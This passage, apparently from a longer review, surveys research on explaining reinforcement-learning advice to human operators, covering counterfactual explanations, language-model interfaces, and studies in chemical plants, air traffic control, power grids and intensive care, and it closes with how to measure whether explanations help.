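Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to control a robot by rearranging its surroundings, but they tested only whether people could find the cause. Finding the cause is already useful to a boiler operator, who would spot a closed drain much faster from a picture of the panel with the drain open than from an action value.

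### A state within reach

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the current state in which the system would choose a different action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman in which the system avoids the shortest path to a pill. An image generator produces the same scene with a nearby ghost removed, and the system then takes the shortest path. This suggests that the system was avoiding the ghost and had not failed to find the path.

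The ghost shows why the system acted as it did, but the player can't remove it. Even a state that looks almost identical to the present one can be hard to reach. An operator who reads "the system would wait if the level were 78% instead of 82%" might need an hour of draining to get there. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads to the altered state. They score each sequence A on three quantities, all of which should be small:

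$$R = \text{number of actions in } A$$

$$F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} P(a)$$

$$S = 1 - P(\text{the system chooses the named action after } A)$$

P(a) is the probability that the system would choose action a at that point. R favours short sequences, F favours sequences the system would plausibly follow, and S favours those that reliably bring about the named action. The program scales R to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. It builds a tree of possible futures, simulates each sequence ten times to estimate S, and returns the state with the lowest total among those where the system chooses the named action.

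Suppose the operator asks when the system would recommend waiting, the three weights are equal and sequences can have up to 20 actions:

| Sequence | R | F | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain for two steps | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reduce the feed water for one step | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Reducing the feed water is quicker, but draining wins because it more often leads to the advice the operator asked about.

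The probabilities in F can depend on the designer's choice of units. Many systems take the action with the highest value, so the program has to convert action values into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For values of −5 and −10, softmax gives closing the valve a probability of 99%. If the designer measured lost output in hundreds of units, the values would be −0.05 and −0.10, and the probability would drop to 51%. The advice would be the same, but the program might choose a different explanation.

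In two small games, the states that RACCER returned always produced the named action, because its search discards states that don't. The image generator's pictures did so only 58% of the time in one game and 46% in the other. RACCER sometimes returned nothing, including for 123 of 500 questions about a grid game in which the player shoots a dragon. In 80 of those cases, a well-trained system would never have taken the named action. An operator could learn from an empty result too, if the screen showed "no reachable state found" instead of an error.

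Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods in a study of the dragon game and analysed the answers of 121 people. Participants studied ten decisions with explanations for each of two systems, then predicted decisions in new situations without explanations. Those who had seen RACCER's states were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen the image generator's, a small but statistically significant difference. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helped compared with no explanation.

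Participants also had to choose which system would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. They were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with the generator, when guessing would give 50%. They didn't rate RACCER's explanations as significantly more actionable either, although the search is meant to find states that people can reach.

Advice that an operator can follow may still be unsafe if it refers to a gauge's reading rather than the quantity the gauge measures. For example, "The system would wait if the level read 78%" is true of a system that relies on the gauge, but an operator could meet that condition by recalibrating the gauge without draining any water. The explanation should name a physical change, and the designer should check that this change lowers the risk.

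### Language models as the interface

Few operators would know which of these methods to ask for. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, had a language model make the choice, though from a different set of tools. Their reinforcement-learning system controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and tries to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. Five copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, handle a question:

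1. The coordinator picks a tool and its settings, or returns an error if nothing fits. The tools can rank the variables that influenced an action, show expected rewards over time or simulate an alternative.
2. If the question requires new program code, the coder writes it and the evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked.
3. If the code fails, the debugger suggests a repair and the coder tries again.
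4. The explainer turns the resulting charts into a short text about the tanks.

At one point the level in a lower tank moves the wrong way before it recovers, and a user might ask why the system doesn't do the opposite. The program simulates the opposite pump settings, which reduce the problem in that tank but increase it in the other and make overall control worse. This is a good answer to "why not?" because it shows what harm the alternative would have done.

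Users can also ask for "more conservative" control, which the program translates into slower changes:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{old}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Here a is the pump voltage at each time step, and α is a number that the language model picks to fit the user's word. If the system raises the voltage from 2 to 4 and α is 0.3, the altered version raises it only to 2.6. But an operator may use "conservative" to mean keeping the water further from the rim, which could require faster changes. The program would then correctly answer a different question from the one the operator asked. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* by showing users how the program interpreted a question before it gives the answer.

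Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions to test how well the language model chose tools. GPT-4.1 picked the right tool for 97.5% of them when its instructions included examples, and the smallest model they tried scored 85% without examples. GPT-4.1 also got all the settings right. The researchers then tested ten requests for a new control rule, such as switching a pump fully on or off, and the debugger reduced the number of both attempts and failures. Newer models would probably do better.

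The researchers did not measure whether the final text helped anyone. They judged the wording themselves from selected examples, and no operators took part. They also wrote the questions, which were probably clearer than those someone would ask while watching a tank overflow. The results support using a language model to select and run a tool, but they are not evidence about operators' decisions.

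### Checking the wording

A language model can run the right tool and still describe the result wrongly, as GPT-4o did when it turned a 27% chance into a high level of confidence. Suppose a model writes: "The level is climbing quickly, so waiting carries a 10% risk of a shutdown. The system would wait only if the risk fell below 2%." A program can check each claim against the computed quantities:

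| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 10% | Compare with the stored probability | Correct |
| The level is climbing quickly | Look for a computed rate of change | Nothing supports it, so remove it |
| The system would wait only below 2% | Run the policy with a risk of 4% | It recommends waiting, so the claim is false |

The last check is the most valuable because a number can look reasonable and still be wrong. It is also the hardest for an operator to do, but a program can quickly run the policy again. Ordinary code should make these comparisons where it can, since a second language model may miss the same mistake. If a claim fails, the interface can instead show a sentence template filled with the computed values.

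These checks can't catch everything. A text can be completely accurate and still omit the lost output, as the minimal proof for the boiler did. The word "because" is also hard to check, since the program may need a full search for causes instead of a single test. The checks also depend on an accurate record. If the program compares a sentence with a surrogate tree that predicts only two-thirds of the policy's actions, it will approve some false reasons.

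### Training explanations on people's decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help people decide well. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write explanations that lead to correct decisions. The task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text, so the study does not explain a learned control policy.

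The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read texts alongside hints from language models, such as a suggestion to look for certain phrases. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. A language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time with the same kind of hints, so hints that work for a language model can evidently fail to help people.

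Shu and colleagues then trained a small model to predict what people would decide after reading a given text and hint. They used its predictions to reward a larger language model:

$$r = \max(1 + \log q,\; -5)$$

Here q is the predicted probability that a person will decide correctly. A hint that is almost certain to mislead people receives a heavy penalty, but never worse than −5.

In a randomized test with 693 people, hints from the trained model led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. The best alternative, a model trained on decisions simulated by a language model, reached 55.1%. Hints from a model trained on an AI judge's preferences led to 51.0%. When the author was an AI, that judge had preferred hints suggesting a human author in more than 83% of cases. The test had no group without hints, so the gain over no explanation is unknown.

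Judging explanations by people's decisions could also work for control systems, but the training would be harder. Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text, but nobody can be sure that a single decision to close a valve was right without seeing what would have happened otherwise. A plant simulator might supply the answers, but collecting thousands of decisions from trained operators would be expensive.

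Rewarding explanations for raising people's accuracy could also encourage overreliance. If most of the system's advice is right, a text can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow it, so the training cases would need to include plenty of wrong advice. Even then, the reward would not measure faithfulness, and a designer would still need to check the text against the computed quantities.

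### Does conversation reduce the work?

Dialogue could prevent overload by letting operators ask for one fact at a time, but then they have to know what to ask. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this trade-off with a planner rather than a learned control policy. A planner searches a complete model of the problem and can calculate exactly which goals conflict. Participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 goals that couldn't all fit, and tried to score as many points as possible in 15 minutes. Sixty-six people could type questions to a language model or click on suggested ones. Another 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got template answers.

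| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

People in the conversation group rated the explanations significantly more helpful, but they did not make significantly better plans or finish sooner. They asked half as many questions, but those questions triggered an average of 41.7 calculations because one question could cover several goals. For example, many people asked whether they could add any other goal without losing the ones they had. A designer could offer that question as a button on the template screen, so the benefit may not come from free conversation itself.

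In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such link. The questions may have helped, but keener participants may have both asked more and planned better.

The pilot study gives the clearest sign that dialogue shifts work to the user. People without specialist knowledge often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers responded by having a language model suggest up to three questions at each step, and in the main study 62% of the questions in the conversation group came from these suggestions. Half of all conversations ended after one question and one answer. For many people, the conversation was therefore much like choosing from a menu that changed with the situation.

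The language model correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. Most mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer without the required calculation. Such a delay matters little when planning an afternoon but could matter a great deal when water is rising. The researchers did not measure whether the final answers described the planner's results correctly.

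Suggested questions, and a line showing how the program interpreted the user's question, could also be useful in a control system, since neither depends on how the system makes its decisions. But the designer again has to choose what matters when writing the suggestions, and they only help an operator who opens the conversation. An operator who expected the system to recommend waiting has no reason to ask about that advice, even when the gauge is stuck, so the system has to show the gauge warning without being asked.

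## Using explanations in control rooms, air traffic control and hospitals

Unlike someone planning a family's afternoon, an operator in a control room has to take time from watching the plant to read an explanation. Professionals also tend to have a plan before any advice appears, and they often have information the system lacks. They are accountable too, so if the boiler shuts down, the operator will have to justify having followed or ignored the advice.

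### A simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a support system in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. Participants dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a temperature control failed and set off many alarms at once, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault.

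The support system has two parts. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities and costs that tracks the plant over time. It finds the likely fault and picks the relevant step of the written procedure. If that step involves setting a controller by hand, the second part, a reinforcement-learning system, suggests the exact value. Its reward falls as the plant's readings move away from their targets.

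The influence diagram also gives a range for the controller, and the screen shows the learned value only if it is within that range. If the range is 40% to 60%, for example, the operator would see a suggestion of 52%, but if the learned value were 75%, the operator would see only "40% to 60%". This check catches large disagreements between the two models, but not a mistake they share.

Every participant could open the written procedures on a screen. One group also had a suggestion box that showed the cause of the fault, a shortened procedure and the suggested value, sometimes before any alarm sounded. The participants were students with little knowledge of chemical engineering. The paper reports 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

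| Measure | Group with the suggestion box, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Closeness to the prescribed control action | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Final condition of the plant | About the same |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower in the detailed results, higher in the abstract and conclusion |
| Overall performance | Lower in the detailed results, higher in the discussion |

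The paper plots these differences but does not test them for significance. The most serious contradiction concerns situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next, because operators depend on it when the support system fails. The other measurements fit the lower figure better. Eye tracking showed that people with the suggestion box looked at it more than at the procedures. They also opened fewer diagrams of the plant, and looking at less information may partly explain why they were faster.

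Abbas and colleagues did not test the explanation separately from the recommendation. The box gave the cause, the steps and the value together, and no group received the value alone. In the trial of the power-plant training assistant, by contrast, both groups received suggestions and only one saw reasons. People who found the suggestions easier to understand in Abbas and colleagues' study tended to have better situational awareness, but this may be because those who understood the plant better found the suggestions clearer.

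During the flood of alarms, even people with the suggestion box struggled to recover the plant and follow the suggested values precisely. Operators would most want help at such a moment, when they have the least time to read it.

### Air traffic control

In air traffic control, time spent reading explanations limits how many aircraft can fly. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the main limit on airspace capacity is controllers' ability to monitor the airspace. Reading for ten seconds about each of 30 aircraft an hour would take five minutes of that hour.

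The decision-support system that Mehmeti and colleagues published in 2025, and in an open version in 2026, is still far from this setting, since it handles only one aircraft and one no-fly zone. Its only explanation is a saliency map, drawn as a bar chart of the system's inputs. The height of each bar depends on how sharply the largest action value changes when that input changes:

$$\text{Saliency} = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s}$$

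Here s is the list of inputs, such as the aircraft's position, its heading and the centre of the no-fly zone. In a sample flight of 315 steps, the bars for the no-fly zone were highest around steps 150 to 200, when the aircraft was passing it. After that, the bar for the target was the highest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the system switching from avoiding the zone to reaching the target.

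That reading is plausible, but the bars don't explain the choice of turn. Like the fuel price in the boiler example, the distance to the target could change the value of every action equally, which would produce a tall bar without affecting which action is best. The no-fly zone also stays in the same place in this simulation, so the network was never trained on other positions, and its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may mean very little.

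Mehmeti and colleagues report no tests with controllers. They plan to add reward decomposition, pictures of the policy and counterfactual explanations. Reward decomposition would let a controller see whether a drop in value came from the no-fly zone or from a longer route.

Qualified controllers take part in some current work on AI agents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which they can watch an agent direct traffic, question it, intervene and replay the run. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses agents with the regulated tests that trainee controllers take. Both methods test how well an agent controls traffic, not whether its explanations help a controller.

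### Power grids and railways

A decision-support tool called GridOptions is already in use in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based tool of its kind to be used in one. It uses an optimization method to find several good options and shows the operator evidence for and against each, rather than recommending one action and defending it. For the boiler, a similar screen might list closing the valve (no risk of shutdown, 5 units of lost output), closing it halfway (some risk, some lost output) and waiting (a 10% risk, no lost output).

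Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that this approach reduces both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. This is reasonable to expect, since an operator can't simply accept a list of options, but they give no measurements to support it. More options also mean more reading, and the designer still has to decide which evidence to put beside each one.

Their own paper is a design proposal from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. Its authors include staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE and of the Swiss railway company SBB. They propose that an AI assistant support people in four ways:

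- *transparency*, or explaining its advice
- *exploration*, or letting people try things out and learn
- *animation*, or prompting people to think or contribute
- *mirroring*, or showing people patterns in their own decisions

Mirroring is the least familiar of these. For example, a train dispatcher might learn that they nearly always hold the freight train when two trains need the same track, even when this causes the longer delay.

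Slides from February by AI4REALNET (2026) show several reinforcement-learning agents for power grids connected to an operator interface and an alarm function. CORDIS, the European Union's portal for research results, reports that the project has demonstrated its framework for power grids, railways and air traffic. These demonstrations show that the software can connect to simulators in all three fields. They did not test whether operators understood the advice or made better decisions with it. No such results appear to be public yet, but they may still come, as the project runs until March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform.

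Railways are at a similar stage. Dispatchers in Switzerland already work with software that monitors trains and suggests alternative routes, but research on rescheduling trains with reinforcement learning takes place mostly in simulators.

### Treating sepsis

The evidence on skilled readers is much better in intensive care. In several experiments, clinicians received real or simulated reinforcement-learning advice about sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) or both. They often disagree about the doses, and nobody can be certain which dose would have been best for a particular patient.

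The best-known system, the AI Clinician, learned from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 actions for the next four hours. Each action pairs one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. Its reward depends on whether the patient survives.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt this system with the records of 18,143 patients and tested it on 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat four real past patients, with a different display for each:

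1. the patient's data, with no advice
2. the data and a recommendation in text
3. the recommendation and a chart of the five measurements that best explained the patient's state
4. the recommendation and a chart comparing five treatments, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each

The researchers picked cases where the system disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points out of 7 more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the chart didn't make them more likely to follow the advice. They chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with every display that included advice, and 33% of the time without advice, a difference of only about two decisions in 24.

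Clinicians rated cases with the chart of treatments 1.08 points harder than cases without advice. They may have had more to think about, as Sivaraman and colleagues suggest. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings.

A more basic weakness of the chart of measurements was that it explained why the system had put a patient in a certain state, but not why patients in that state should receive a certain treatment. An accurate explanation of one step in the calculation can still leave out the step that the reader doubts. For example, one clinician wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. The chart did not explain this, and the clinician rejected the advice.

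### Accepting half the advice

Most experiments count advice as either accepted or rejected, but 12 of the 24 clinicians in this study did something in between, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or start with one treatment and add the other a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. Of the other 12, seven ignored the advice throughout, three followed it completely or not at all, depending on the case, and two accepted some part of it every time.

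Explanations based on action values are less reliable when operators modify the system's recommendations, because these values assume that the system's policy will make every later decision. A doctor who gives the fluid now but plans to ignore the next recommendation can't expect the predicted result. Closing the boiler valve halfway may also be an action that the model doesn't include. An interface could let operators enter what they intend to do and then calculate the expected results, if the system has a simulator or a model for this.

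Skill affected what clinicians wanted from an explanation. Eleven of the 24 said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to check whether more fluid would help. The system had no access to these tests. A useful explanation might therefore include the test result that would reverse the advice, like the 5% threshold for the boiler.

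Clinicians also compared the advice with normal practice. The system's third level of fluid, the middle one, was 75 ml over four hours, and one clinician likened it to sprinkling water on the patient. The figure was low because the designers had divided the recorded doses into levels, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods. The designers could easily explain this, but correcting the levels would help more.

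Several clinicians said they would first want rigorous evidence that the system improves patients' outcomes, which no explanation of a single decision can provide. This evidence may matter more than any chart explaining a decision to someone who has to answer for a patient's death.

### The same advice with and without reasons

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) made the comparison missing from the chemical-plant study. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. For each patient, a doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation showing which measurements had mattered most.

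| Extra information | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI suggestions clearly changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanations made almost no difference. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

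Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may have had as much influence as it could. The explanation was also very simple, and some doctors thought the measurements it listed made no medical sense. A list of important measurements also gives a doctor little to act on, since it doesn't show what would have led to a different dose.

The explanation may have been useful even though the average didn't change. An ideal explanation would make doctors follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, and the two effects could cancel out. The researchers could not separate these effects because there was no agreed right dose.

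### Catching unsafe advice

Overreliance is easier to measure if some of the advice is plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw advice on a large screen, and could then change the doses. They also had to decide whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

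No real AI system produced the advice. The researchers wrote it themselves, with safe doses for four patients and extreme overdoses or underdoses for the other two. They also wrote four explanations in forms that reinforcement-learning systems can produce:

- a description of how much higher the recommended action's value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
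- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training

In Festor and colleagues' experiment, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes physicians who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. The researchers reasonably expect that a senior colleague would usually have caught the mistake, but nobody gave a second opinion in the experiment.

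Physicians failed to stop about one in six dangerous recommendations, although they had no time pressure and the doses were extreme. Subtler errors would probably have been harder to catch. After half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the physician to accept the advice. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way.

A real system should give unsafe advice far less often than one time in three. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians kept stopping advice at the same rates, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. A hospital therefore could not treat every rejection as a sign that the system had failed. Rejecting a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake either, since several doses can be reasonable.

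In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined whether the explanations had helped by analysing where 19 of these physicians looked. The advice screen as a whole received 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians looked no more at the patient's chart and monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

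So physicians noticed that something was wrong without searching the explanations or the patient's data for the reason. They had chosen a dose before seeing the advice, and probably just compared the two. Choosing first may have protected them from relying too much on the advice, but the experiment didn't test this, because no group saw the advice straight away.

The design also made the explanations unlikely to help, because the researchers used the same four for each patient whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous. No physician saw the advice without explanations. The study shows that skilled people can reject extreme advice by relying on their own judgement. It leaves open whether a faithful explanation would help with advice that looks reasonable but rests on a faulty reading.

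Other research is worrying. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people without medical training followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. In another, about choosing antidepressants, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. People may trust advice simply because it comes with an explanation. Usefulness ratings are not a reliable way to detect this problem. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they had looked at each.

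### When to interrupt

If people have little time to read, an explanation should appear only when it is worth the interruption. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this into a rule. They used a treasure-hunting game in which drones search a maze and recommend a route to a human player, updating it as they get new sensor readings. The rule estimates how far the new recommendation departs from what the player expects, using two quantities:

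$$D = \big|\,\text{reward from the new route} - \text{reward the player expects}\,\big|$$

$$T = \sum_{s'} \gamma^{\,d(s',\,s_h)}$$

The sum for T runs over every square s′ that lies on one of the two routes but not on both. The distance from the player's current square s_h is d, and γ is a number below 1 that makes nearby differences count for more. The program can't read the player's mind, so it assumes that the player still expects the route and reward from the last update. It then calculates the value V of a justification and compares it with the cost C of interrupting:

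$$V = \max\big(\alpha D,\;\; \beta T,\;\; \eta D + \kappa T\big), \qquad \text{justify if } V - C > 0$$

The designer sets the cost and the four weights α, β, η and κ. Suppose that γ is 0.5, α and β are 1, η and κ are 0.8, and an interruption costs 1:

| What changes | D | T | V | Justify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new route turns back at once: the routes differ in two squares 1 away and two squares 2 away | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
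| The routes differ only in two squares 3 away | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | No |
| The routes differ in two squares 2 away and two squares 3 away, and the reward changes moderately | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.08 | Yes |
| The route stays the same, but the expected find falls from three treasures to one | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

In the third row, neither difference alone is large enough to justify an interruption, but together they are. The fourth row shows a weakness in the rule, because the player gets an explanation although the advice hasn't changed and there is nothing to decide. The researchers took the idea from value-of-information theory, in which information is normally worth only as much as it improves decisions, but their rule measures surprise.

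For the boiler, a designer could estimate the improvement from the value of each action. Closing the valve is worth 5 units more than waiting. If operators reject this advice 40% of the time and a good explanation would cut that to 20%, showing the explanation gains an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. The system should show it if the time spent reading it loses less than 1 unit. The estimate requires data on how often operators reject the advice, and it assumes the advice is right. If the advice is wrong because the gauge has stuck, an explanation that makes operators more likely to follow it does harm.

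### What the timing study found

Luebbers and colleagues tested the timing of justifications on ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students watched recordings of three games and rated, from 1 to 5, how useful a justification would be at certain moments. The average rating was 2.34 for justifications on all 21 turns, 2.74 for one every four turns and 4.16 for the five moments the rule picked.

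The rule evidently finds moments when people would like an explanation, but that doesn't show that explaining every turn makes the good explanations less useful. If five of the 21 justifications had scored 4.16 and the other 16 had scored 1.8, the average would still have been close to 2.34. The students also only watched, so nobody knows whether the timing would have changed their decisions.

In a larger experiment, 91 people recruited online played the game themselves. Everyone who received justifications got them at times set by the rule, so the experiment compared their content, not their timing. One group read about expected results, such as how many moves it would take to find a treasure on the new route and on the old one. A second group saw evidence, namely the chances of finding treasure at different places on the map. A third group saw the recommended route with no justification.

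| | Expected results | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 seconds | 2.06 seconds | 1.90 seconds |
| Trust in the system (out of 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who read about expected results followed the drones' advice most, although they trusted the system less than people who saw the evidence. They also found the most treasure, because the advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same explanations could cause overreliance if the advice were poor, since they give people little to question. The researchers recommend explaining expected results when the system is more capable than the person or time is short, and showing evidence when the person has expertise to contribute.

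Their advice is sensible, but a designer has to know in advance which case applies. A boiler control system may make better decisions than the operator on most days and much worse ones when the gauge sticks. The explanation "Closing the valve saves 5 units on average" would be just as persuasive then. With "The gauge reads high, which means a 10% risk of shutdown", the operator can at least see which reading to check.

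### Always, on request or on disagreement

None of these studies compared all three ways of timing an explanation, and Luebbers and colleagues had no condition in which players could ask for one. But each way has a different weakness:

| When the explanation appears | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Operators don't need to ask | It takes up attention on routine decisions, and people may stop reading it |
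| On request | It costs almost no time until an operator wants it | Operators may not ask when they most need to |
| On disagreement | It appears when there is a conflict to settle | It stays hidden when the operator and the system make the same mistake |

In hospital experiments that showed explanations automatically, doctors had four explanations in front of them, but there was no clear sign that they looked at them more when the advice was dangerous. These results give little reason to fill a screen with explanations. Explanations on request suit experts better, since experts already agree with much of the advice, but operators facing a flood of alarms have no time to ask for them.

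Showing an explanation when the operator disagrees with a recommendation requires knowing what the operator intends to do. Luebbers and colleagues guess this from the last recommendation, which is a poor guide to the intentions of professionals who make their own plans. Festor and colleagues asked physicians to enter a dose first. A hospital program could then compare the physician's dose with its own and explain only large differences. Entering a dose takes time, but it adds less work if the physician has to record a prescription anyway. Entering a plan for every aircraft would be much harder for an air traffic controller.

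Software might also detect from operators' behaviour that they need help. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the plant's readings, its alarms and participants' actions to predict who would fail to control the plant. It identified failures during the flood of alarms with 95.8% accuracy, often well before they happened. The researchers suggest that such a model could trigger warnings or offer to take over some of the work, but they have not yet tested this on people. Reducing the workload of an operator who is already falling behind may help more than giving them another explanation.

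The greatest danger of explaining advice only when the system and the operator disagree is that every explanation becomes an argument against the operator. Sometimes the operator is right, and a persuasive explanation will then lead them to replace a good decision with a bad one. The message should therefore make the advice as easy to reject as to accept. For an operator who plans to wait, it could read: "The system recommends closing the valve because the gauge reads high. If you have checked the level and it is normal, wait."

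## Testing whether operators can use the explanation

A message such as "If you have checked the level and it is normal, wait" looks easy to reject, but only a test with operators can show whether they reject the advice when they should. That test should come late, because operators' time is expensive and a computer can find some faults without them. Saulières describes a division of evaluation methods into calculations that need no people, simple tasks with laypeople and realistic tasks with experts. A designer of a boiler display could work in roughly that order:

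1. *Name the decision.* Write down what the operator has to decide, and which decision is right in each test case.
2. *Check faithfulness by computer.* Generate explanations for many states and compare each claim with what the system computed. If 300 randomly chosen explanations contain no false claim, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all explanations do. Rare emergencies need their own sample.
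3. *Ask a few operators what the text means.* Even three or four people may reveal that they take "10% risk" to mean the next hour when it covers the whole shift.
4. *Compare groups in a simulator,* with and without the explanation.
5. *Try it beside real work.* Keep the existing procedure in charge at first, and keep measuring for weeks, since operators may stop reading once the display is no longer new.

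Testing an explanation with operators can't replace checking whether it is faithful, because people who get the right advice can make excellent decisions even when the explanation on the screen is false.

### Matching the measure to the task

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation, and should choose the measure by its purpose. For an operator, the main options are:

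| Operator's task | What to measure | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the system's next action | Correct predictions in new situations | If the system waits nine times in ten, always guessing "wait" scores 90% |
| Decide whether to follow advice | Good advice accepted and bad advice rejected, as separate figures | A single accuracy figure hides overreliance |
| Find a fault | Faults correctly located, and false alarms when nothing is wrong | With only three possible faults, guessing finds a third of them |
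| Work later without help | Performance with the advice and explanation switched off | Practice alone improves performance |

Gyevnar and Towers point out that a prediction test rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, because such an explanation gives away the answer. A prediction test is also the wrong test for an operator who already has the advice on the screen.

Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can affect or change people's behaviour. A useful explanation must meet this condition, but the condition is weak, because an explanation that leads an operator to abandon a correct plan also meets it.

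For decisions about advice, two groups can have the same accuracy and behave very differently. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Group B | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Group A simply follows the system's advice. Group B catches most of the system's mistakes but also rejects some good advice. Which is better depends on how often the system is wrong in practice and how serious each kind of error is.

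Suppose an explanation raises the rejection of bad advice from 40% to 60%, but lowers the acceptance of good advice from 95% to 90%. If following bad advice loses 100 units and rejecting good advice loses 5, the explanation reduces total losses only when more than about 1.2% of the advice is wrong. A test in which a third of the advice was wrong would make the explanation look very successful, even though it would do slightly more harm than good in a plant where 1% was wrong.

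### What satisfaction, trust and felt understanding can show

Ratings are useful for finding out which words confuse people and whether operators would leave a display switched on, but they are poor evidence of understanding. People preferred simplified text to a decision tree, even though the tree helped them predict a car's behaviour better. Players who saw a robot's confidence figure felt they understood the robot better but were worse at naming its faulty part.

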